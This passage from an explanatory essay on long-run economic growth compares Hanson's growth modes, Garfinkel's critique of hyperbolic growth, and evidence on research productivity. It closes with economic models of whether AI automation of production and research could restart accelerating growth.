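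Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming mostly replaced hunting. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farms.

The labels "farming" and "industry" fit awkwardly, because the industry term becomes larger than the farming term only in 2020, so much of the twentieth-century economy outside agriculture must belong to the "farming" mode. Hanson suggests that the newer mode may really be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

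The fit also implies that growth should still be speeding up, from 5.0% a year in 2000 to 5.5% in 2020. Actual growth in the 2010s was 3.5%, or a little over 4% with De Long's allowance for new goods. The recent slowdown is therefore a problem for Hanson's model as well as for hyperbolic growth.

### A doubling time measured in days

Hanson's extrapolation assumes that a faster mode is possible and that the next speed-up will resemble earlier ones. The three speed-ups in the table were by factors of about 150, 250 and 140. Dividing 6.3 years by each gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, which is 9 to 16 days.

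The date of the next growth mode is less clear. If industry produced as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson gets 2067 or 2075 by counting only the industry term's doublings after it becomes dominant.

Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time rests on two transitions in world output and one in the growth of animal brains, which he admits is not directly comparable. The forecast also starts from an uncertain industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, since the world economy has never doubled that fast. If the true figure is about 20 years, as seen since the 1970s, the industrial economy doubles about 45 times as fast as the farming economy did, rather than 140 times. Dividing 20 years by the three speed-ups (150, 250 and 45) then gives a next doubling time of between one and five months.

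Another of Hanson's fits, a sum of four exponentials, is almost as accurate, with an average error of 1.8%. It gives a next doubling time between 18 days and four years. When he announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), his range was one month to four years.

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900. The four-exponential version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold because it put the switch to industry 40 years too late. Its estimate of industry's doubling time was almost exactly right, though, and he concludes that the method is better at predicting growth rates than dates.

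Hanson also allows that the economy may be nearing fundamental limits, in which case no faster mode will come. In the abstract of his final version, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century. According to Cold Takes, the extrapolation is a reasonable best guess, but there is no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern.

A series of exponential modes can still reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose each new mode grows 150 times faster than the last and lasts for nine doublings. If the next mode doubles output every two weeks, it lasts about four months. The mode after it lasts less than a day, and the third lasts a few minutes. Infinitely many modes then fit into less than five months.

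Roodman mainly objects that Hanson's formula depends on the date and not on the state of the economy. Taken literally, the formula implies that industry was already growing two million years ago but was too small to notice. Hanson's more plausible interpretation is that a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The size of the economy then matters, as it does in Kremer's model, but it triggers occasional jumps instead of continuously raising the growth rate.

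### Garfinkel's case against one long trend

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but doubts that this continued an older trend. He mainly disputes Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century.

He first objects to the data. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

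Even if we trust the figures, they also show little acceleration before industrialization. Garfinkel fitted an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power b, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later data one point at a time. If b is zero, growth is exponential. His estimate of b was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. Giving longer periods more weight made it significant earlier, but that result depended mostly on the single period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE and disappeared without it.

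Roodman's population series shows the same pattern. Growth jumped around the time farming spread, but the doubling time then changed little. It was about 990 years until the year 1 and 1,080 years between 1 and 1500.

Fits to the whole record show acceleration, but Garfinkel points out that a single jump is enough to produce this result. If a population did not grow at all before 1700 and grew by 2% a year afterwards, the same regression would give a value of b well above zero. A positive b therefore shows only that growth is faster now than it used to be, which nobody disputes.

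Garfinkel leans towards a "phase transition" explanation, in which something removed a barrier to growth. Before industrialisation, nearly all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, so the supply of land limited production until coal removed that constraint. He also notes that growth between 1500 and 1800 owed a lot to a one-off event, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas.

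He doesn't think the evidence establishes his view. He considers the two accounts about equally plausible, and is most confident that we know very little about growth before industrialization.

### The replies

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the year 1 are too poor to show acceleration before 1500. But he argued that discarding them also removes evidence against continuous growth, including the slow first millennium. The remaining data show very slow growth before farming and clear acceleration after 1500, which a continuous model explains with fewer adjustable numbers.

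Christiano also preferred to compare growth over very long periods. Between the years 1 and 1500, population in Roodman's series rose 2.6-fold. At that rate it would have grown about 600-fold in the previous ten thousand years, but the series shows only a 42-fold rise, so growth must have sped up at some point. But this argument depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. If the population was 237 million instead of 168 million, which is well within HYDE's margin of error, the average growth rate was the same in both periods.

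Garfinkel listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, education and scientific research. Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because something must have made all seven change together. Garfinkel answered that some of the changes caused others. The economic historian Robert Allen, for instance, argues that expanding trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal then made labour-saving machines worth developing.

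Roodman objected that much of Garfinkel's critique tests whether the exponent B equals 1. Any positive B leads to a singularity, so evidence against B = 1 is not evidence against hyperbolic growth in general. Roodman therefore estimates B from the data.

The date at which a smooth hyperbola becomes infinite depends heavily on the exponent B and on the starting point. With B = 1, a curve through Roodman's population figures for 5000 BCE and the year 1 becomes infinite in about the year 150, which is absurd. With B = 0.5, the date is about 1040, or about 1830 if the curve starts from the 10,000 BCE figure instead.

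Garfinkel accepted the point about B. His estimate for the data up to 1700 ranges from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes 1 but includes zero, and its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55.

Roodman also objected that Garfinkel, like Hanson and most others, had no explicit model of errors. Suppose someone claims that population follows a curve f(t) plus an error e. If e can be anything, every curve fits, because the error absorbs whatever the curve misses. The claim is testable only if it specifies how the errors should behave, for example that they are independent of one another and average zero. A wrong curve will then tend to be noticeable because it is too low for several periods in a row and then too high.

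Kremer did check his errors in this way, and Roodman thought Garfinkel had overlooked this in his example of a single jump. But Roodman's own model fails the same kind of test, because its errors cluster. He told Garfinkel that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, though he knew of no simple equations that would produce them.

### Two jumps that look like a hyperbola

A constructed example shows why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. Suppose output starts at 1 and grows exponentially through three eras, with doubling times of 1,600, 400 and 100 years. The first two eras each last four doublings, and the third is ongoing. The growth rate therefore changes only twice, in years 6,400 and 8,000.

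The hyperbola in the table is

Y = (1 − t/8,533)^(−2),

which has B = 0.5 and becomes infinite in year 8533.

| Year | Three exponential eras | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3200 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 6400 | 16 | 16 |
| 7200 | 64 | 41 |
| 8000 | 256 | 256 |
| 8200 | 1,024 | 655 |
| 8400 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 8500 | 8,192 | 65,536 |

A historian with figures only for years 0, 6400, 8000 and 8400 would find that the hyperbola fits them perfectly. Between those dates, the exponential series is never more than about 60% above the curve, which is within HYDE's margins of error for the year 1 and earlier. But by year 8500, the hyperbola is about to become infinite and is eight times higher than the exponential series, which is still growing at 0.7% a year in its third era.

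I chose the jumps to fall exactly on the curve, and less regular jumps would fit less well. With accurate figures for every century, the pattern of errors would also show the eras, because the hyperbola would be too low throughout each one. A single figure from the middle of each era is not enough data to see this.

### What would separate the two views

The best test is whether growth sped up within the farming era. Population rose from 5 million to 438 million between 5000 BCE and 1500. If growth accelerated continuously, with B at about 0.55, the underlying growth rate should have risen roughly twelvefold over that period, whereas under a single steady farming mode it should not have risen. An accurate population figure for even one date near the middle of the period would help a great deal.

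Separate regions offer another test. If size drives growth continuously, each region's growth rate should rise as its population does, including between technological revolutions. If new modes of growth are responsible, a region's growth rate should jump when people there adopt a new way of life, then level off.

Data since 1500 are better but less useful for deciding between continuous acceleration and separate jumps. Both views are consistent with several centuries of rising growth rates, since Hanson's switch to industry lasts more than 400 years.

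### Newer estimates of ancient growth

Most new evidence comes from radiocarbon dating. More people leave more charcoal, bones and other organic waste, so archaeologists use the number of dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population. *p3k14c, a synthetic global database of archaeological radiocarbon dates*, published in 2022, brought together dates from around the world. Population estimates based on these dates don't depend on the *Atlas of World Population History*, but they have their own problems. Archaeologists dig more in some places than others, remains decay, and the amount of waste grows more slowly than population.

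In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) used the database to study eight regions and found a major upward shift in each, at dates ranging from about 8500 BCE in the Middle East to about 350 BCE in Australia. During these expansions, growth tended to speed up as population rose and then slow down again, in five to ten waves per region. They compared this with the Industrial Revolution, when population growth also rose with population size.

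These results partly support both views. Growth rises with size, as the continuous view predicts, but it does so in separate bursts that fade. The method may also exaggerate the link between size and growth. Lima and colleagues selected periods of expansion before fitting their model, and they smoothed the data with a 200-year average, which can make a sudden jump look gradual.

Other regional studies also find booms and busts. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) finds that the population of the central Mediterranean began to grow around 6150 BCE, peaked around 5550 BCE and then declined for about a thousand years. Earlier studies of Europe had found one strong growth phase between about 6250 and 5250 BCE. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) finds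 two booms there with a stagnant period between them. Estimates with wide gaps between dates can miss such swings.

The archaeological record also makes Hanson's first two modes harder to distinguish. *A model of long-term population growth* (2024) reports long periods of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, among foragers as well as farmers. Lima and colleagues cite evidence that some foraging and farming populations grew at similar rates over thousands of years. Hunting populations could evidently grow much faster than one doubling every 224,000 years, so setbacks must have cancelled most of their growth.

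World totals still depend mainly on the older guesses. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted curves to HYDE's figures and found that population grew nearly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated slowly until about 1693, after which population followed a much steeper hyperbola. In his equations, the growth rate jumps at that point from about 0.09% to 0.39% a year. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) likewise finds that a simple hyperbola describes world population only from about 1680 to 1966.

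Both results suggest gradual acceleration combined with at least one jump. But the early part of Yakovenko's fit is weak evidence, because HYDE largely interpolates between older estimates. Roodman left HYDE's population figures out of his analysis because interpolated values add data points without adding information.

Growth may not be exponential even within the industrial era. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that, across countries and periods, productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) tends to rise by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. Productivity's growth rate therefore falls as its level rises. This would fit Hanson's version of the jump view less well than one Garfinkel mentions, in which each breakthrough sets off a surge of growth that gradually fades.

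## Why acceleration stopped and whether machines could restart it

For thousands of years, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. The number of researchers still grew much faster than the population, but productivity growth did not speed up to match. In the model economists developed to explain this, growth settles at a rate that depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and it fades if that number stops growing.

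Machines that can do research might restore the feedback between output and new ideas, because higher output could pay for more of them without waiting for more births. Whether growth would then explode depends largely on which tasks still need people.

### World growth since 1950

The table uses Roodman's figures up to 2019 and World Bank growth rates after that.

| Period | GWP growth (% a year) |
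|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.6 |
| 1960–1970 | 4.9 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.0 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.8 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.8 |

The world economy has grown more slowly in every decade since 1970 than it did in the 1950s and 1960s. The pandemic lowered the growth rate for the most recent decade, but Roodman notes that countries such as China have added to recent world growth by catching up with richer ones, which they can do only once.

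GWP growth fell from 4.8% a year between 1950 and 1973 to 3.3% between 1973 and 2025. Population growth fell from 1.9% to 1.4%, and growth in output per person from 2.9% to 1.8%. Slower population growth therefore accounts directly for about a third of the slowdown.

Growth stopped accelerating much earlier in the richest countries than in the world as a whole. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, apart from the Great Depression and the recovery from it. Davidson uses the United States to represent the economic frontier, the countries with the best technology and highest incomes, though he notes that growth in England and Western Europe has been less steady. World output kept accelerating for decades longer because other countries industrialized and world population growth kept rising until the 1960s.

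Garrett attributes the slowdown to fuel discoveries that no longer kept up with civilization's size. Most growth economists look instead at births and research.

### Fewer children

Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Death rates usually fall first, so population grows faster for a while, and then birth rates fall too.

Davidson dates the turning point at the frontier to about 1880. Before then, extra output led to more people. Afterwards, people had fewer children as output rose, perhaps because they chose to spend more on educating each one, as in Galor and Weil's model.

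When births stopped rising with output, growth lost the strongest part of the feedback in Kremer's model, in which any speed-up in technology soon produces many more potential inventors. Societies can still invest output in more machines and research, but each extra machine adds less when there are no extra workers to use it. Davidson argues that capital and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating.

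The dates don't fit this explanation well. World population growth did not peak until 1968, almost ninety years after the turning point at the frontier. The theory can still work if the frontier countries did most of the research, since their populations were then the ones that mattered. But the number of researchers in those countries rose rapidly throughout the twentieth century. In the United States, it has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s, by a measure based on research spending, while the population has less than tripled. A shortage of births can't explain why this increase in research effort failed to raise the growth rate.

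### More researchers for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers. If 100 researchers once produced 2% growth a year and it now takes 200 to produce the same growth, research productivity has halved. The paper estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of highly skilled workers, so the estimate reflects equipment as well as staff.

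For the US economy as a whole, the number of researchers rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth roughly halved. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that pace it halves every 14 years, so the number of researchers must double in that time to keep growth steady.

These totals could be misleading, because researchers might be spreading out over more products, each as easy to improve as ever. Bloom and colleagues also looked at single products. The best-known example is the computer chip. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

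Farming and medicine show a similar pattern. Research on corn seeds grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, but yields rose no faster. US regulators approved about a fifth as many new drugs per unit of research in 2015 as in 1970. Among individual firms, research productivity fell by 8–10% a year.

### Whether ideas are really harder to find

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of ideas from growth instead of counting them. If regulation or weaker competition slowed growth, this method would wrongly attribute the slowdown to less productive researchers. Fort and colleagues add that a model of diminishing returns can fit any industry or period if economists can choose a new exponent for each one.

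They matched census records for all US private firms with employees to the patents those firms received. Their data also show R&D roughly tripling since 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose. The decline that earlier researchers had found appears only among publicly traded companies, and even those companies produced more highly cited and breakthrough patents per dollar.

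Fort and colleagues also followed individual firms over time. A firm that doubled its R&D spending would have received about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s. Firms with growing patent portfolios still raised their sales per worker by at least as much as before. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, but the steady link between patents and sales per worker suggests that patents have not become worthless. A bigger problem is that a firm's new sales can come at the expense of other firms. Suppose a new spreadsheet program earns its maker $100 million a year and replaces an older program that earned $80 million. The maker's records show the whole $100 million, but the industry's sales have risen by only $20 million.

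Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, find signs of this in US manufacturing. The return on an extra dollar of R&D doubled between the 1970s and the 2010s. Since interest rates and the after-tax cost of R&D fell over that period, they infer that firms demanded higher returns because their innovations were becoming obsolete faster. In software, for example, VisiCalc, the first widely used spreadsheet program for personal computers, came out in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals. Lotus overtook it in 1983.

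Ando and colleagues also argue that if research productivity were falling by 8–10% a year, managers would have noticed and cut research budgets. This is less convincing, because a 1% improvement is worth twice as much in an industry twice the size. Firms may therefore keep spending more even if each improvement gets harder to find.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, suggest that research productivity also fell because the expanding research sector drew in less able people, lowering the average ability of researchers. They attribute a substantial part of the decline in productivity to this. The effect should be temporary, because it lasts only while the share of people in research keeps rising.

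The result also depends on measuring growth in percentages. If productivity rises by constant amounts instead, as Philippon found in *Additive Growth* (2022), Bloom and colleagues' method exaggerates the decline in research productivity. But if 23 times as many researchers add the same absolute amount each year, each still adds only a twenty-third as much as before.

The United States now uses far more research effort to get the same or slower growth. The objections change the explanation for this more than the fact itself, and they cast doubt on any single estimate of how steeply returns to research diminish.

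### Growth that depends on more researchers

Jones turned these facts into a model that economists call semi-endogenous, because research drives growth inside the model but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which comes from outside it. It uses the same research equation as Kremer's model,

dA/dt = θ A^φ N^λ,

where A is still technology but N is now the number of researchers. If a constant share of people do research, N grows at the same rate n as the population, and the earlier equation for the growth rate of technology, g, becomes

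d ln g/dt = λn − (1 − φ)g.

In Kremer's model, n rose along with g and could drive growth to infinity. Here n does not depend on g, so only the negative feedback remains. This is the levelling-off case of the general equation for growth rates, with a = λn and b = −(1 − φ). Growth stops changing when the two terms are equal, at

g = λn/(1 − φ).

If φ were 1, there would be no diminishing returns, and the growth rate would rise with the number of researchers. With λ = 1, a 23-fold increase in researchers would have raised annual growth from 2% to 46%. That didn't happen, which is the main evidence that φ is below 1.

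In this model, permanently increasing the share of people who do research makes technology grow faster only for a while. The growth rate then returns to λn/(1 − φ), though the level of technology stays permanently higher than it would have been.

If the number of researchers stops growing, n is zero and the solution is

g(t) = g₀ / [1 + (1 − φ)g₀t],

so growth fades towards zero without quite reaching it.

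The next table uses λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, the latter based on the US data of Bloom and colleagues. Before year 0, the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, close to the US average since the 1930s, so technology grows by 4/3.1, or 1.3% a year. From year 0, the growth in researchers either continues at 4% a year, slows to 1% or stops.

| Year | Researchers grow 4% a year | Researchers grow 1% a year | Number of researchers constant |
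|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 0.78% | 0.65% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 0.59% | 0.43% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 0.45% | 0.26% |
| Technology in year 100 (year 0 = 1) | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

When the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of technology halves in 25 years. With Kremer's φ of 0.4, it falls much more slowly, from 2% a year to 0.9% after a century.

Researchers cannot outnumber the population, so their number can't grow faster than the population forever. If 1% of people do research today and the number of researchers grows three percentage points a year faster than the population, everyone will be a researcher in about 150 years.

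Population growth is also slowing. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. In more than half of all countries, the figure is below 2.1, roughly the number needed to keep a population constant in the long run. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

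To reach 10.3 billion in 2085, the population would have to grow by about 0.4% a year on average. If the share of people doing research stayed constant, the formula would give long-run technology growth of 0.1% a year with φ = −2.1, or 0.8% with Kremer's numbers. After the population peaked, the formula would give zero growth or less. More people in poorer countries could become researchers and delay the slowdown, perhaps for decades, but Davidson considers stagnation this century highly plausible.

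### Machines that produce and do research

Davidson argues that growth could speed up if AI systems took the role people once had in the feedback loop. More ideas would raise output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

Suppose machines do all the work, so that output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines. If people invest a constant share s of output and nothing wears out, then

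dK/dt = sAK,

and the number of machines grows at the rate sA. If technology A improves by 2% a year without any help from machines, the growth rate of K itself rises by 2% a year. Starting at 5%, it reaches 10% after 35 years and 20% after 70. This is double-exponential growth, which is finite at every date.

Now let machines do the research too, so that dA/dt = θA^φK^λ. Dividing one equation by the other gives

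dA/dK = (θ/s) A^(φ−1) K^(λ−1).

Integrating shows that A eventually becomes proportional to K^(λ/(2−φ)). The growth rate of K then rises as that power of K, which makes growth hyperbolic with

B = λ/(2 − φ).

With λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, B is 0.24. If the number of machines were growing by 5% a year on this path, that number would reach infinity in about 82 years, despite the steeply diminishing returns. Land or raw materials that machines could not replace would weaken this result.

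After reviewing such models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, but automating only research might not. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) likewise found that explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated both production and research, but that tasks left to people could hold growth back.

Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. He considers it plausible by 2100 but far from certain. In the largest expert survey he found, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until then. However, the survey gave respondents only twentieth-century growth rates and didn't mention advanced AI.

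### A task that only people can do

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the main argument for slow gains. Tasks such as rewiring an old building or helping a confused patient through the night may need people for decades. If production requires some of every task, the scarce ones, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit output however cheap everything else becomes.

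The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the economy can't do without any task. Suppose σ is 1/2 and

1/Y = 0.95/X + 0.05/H,

where X is the output of automated tasks and H the output of tasks that only people can do. This is the formula Hanson used to join growth modes, with a = −1 and weights added. X, H and Y all start at 1, and human tasks account for only 5% of spending. Machines then raise X by 20% a year, while people raise H by 0.5%.

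| Year | Total output Y | Growth of output (% a year) | Human tasks' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 10 | 5.7 | 15 | 27% |
| 20 | 16 | 5.9 | 72% |
| 30 | 22 | 1.5 | 95% |
| 50 | 26 | 0.5 | 99.9% |

Automated tasks become so cheap that people spend almost all their money on the tasks humans still do, and growth falls to the rate at which human work improves. Even if X were infinite, output could be at most 20 times H.

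This example gives both sides of the debate some support, because growth ends up slower than it is today, but only after output has risen sixteenfold in twenty years. The ceiling on output depends heavily on σ. Infinite productivity in 95% of the economy raises output only 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, but 8,000-fold if σ is 3/4. These ceilings assume that no workers move from automated jobs into the remaining human ones. If some did, H would rise and so would the ceiling.

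Jones and Tonetti's general formula for the gain in output from infinite productivity in some tasks is

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of spending that those tasks account for at the start. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by 2% if σ is 1/2. If cognitive work accounts for a third of output, the gain is 50% with the same σ, but less than 20% with σ at 0.3.

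### How fast the loop might run

Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas make more automation possible. In one version, machines improve at the rate they have in US private business since 1950, and growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income in this second version becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

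They summarize the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ. In their main scenario, where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth is explosive if Φ is above 1. Below 1, growth in income per person eventually settles at

Φn/(1 − Φ).

Φ is 2.06 in the computer version and 0.95 in the private business version, which is very close to the boundary. With population growing by 1% a year, as Jones and Tonetti assume, a Φ of 0.95 implies eventual growth of 19% a year, while a Φ of 0.90 would give 9%. If the population stopped growing, as the United Nations projects, growth would eventually fade to zero in both cases. The slow acceleration over the next few decades is therefore a more reliable result than the model's implications for the distant future. The inputs are also uncertain, since Jones and Tonetti relied on an AI research tool to estimate which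 tasks firms had already automated.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a much faster result from a simulation based on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

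Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI software could improve itself at an accelerating rate even on a fixed stock of computers. If software does the research, making it twice as efficient has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. Replacing N with A in the research equation gives

d ln g/dt = [λ − (1 − φ)]g,

so software progress accelerates if λ/(1 − φ) is above 1. This ratio can be estimated by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. With φ = −2.1 and λ = 1, the values for the whole US economy, it is only about 0.3. For AI software, Forethought finds that it is probably above 1. But it measures research effort by the number of human researchers, which leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments. If that growth caused some of the past progress, the true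 ratio is lower.

Even rapid improvement in software might have a limited effect on the wider economy. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. US growth nevertheless stayed near 2% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back total output. Those who expect machines to restart acceleration can fairly reply that earlier computers automated only some tasks, while their argument concerns machines that can do nearly all of them.

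The dispute over research productivity also affects whether machines could restart acceleration. If ideas have become harder to find, a huge number of automated researchers would help directly. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the findings of Fort and colleagues cast doubt on this remedy. If regulation, weak competition or slow adoption is holding growth back, more researchers would not remove those obstacles.
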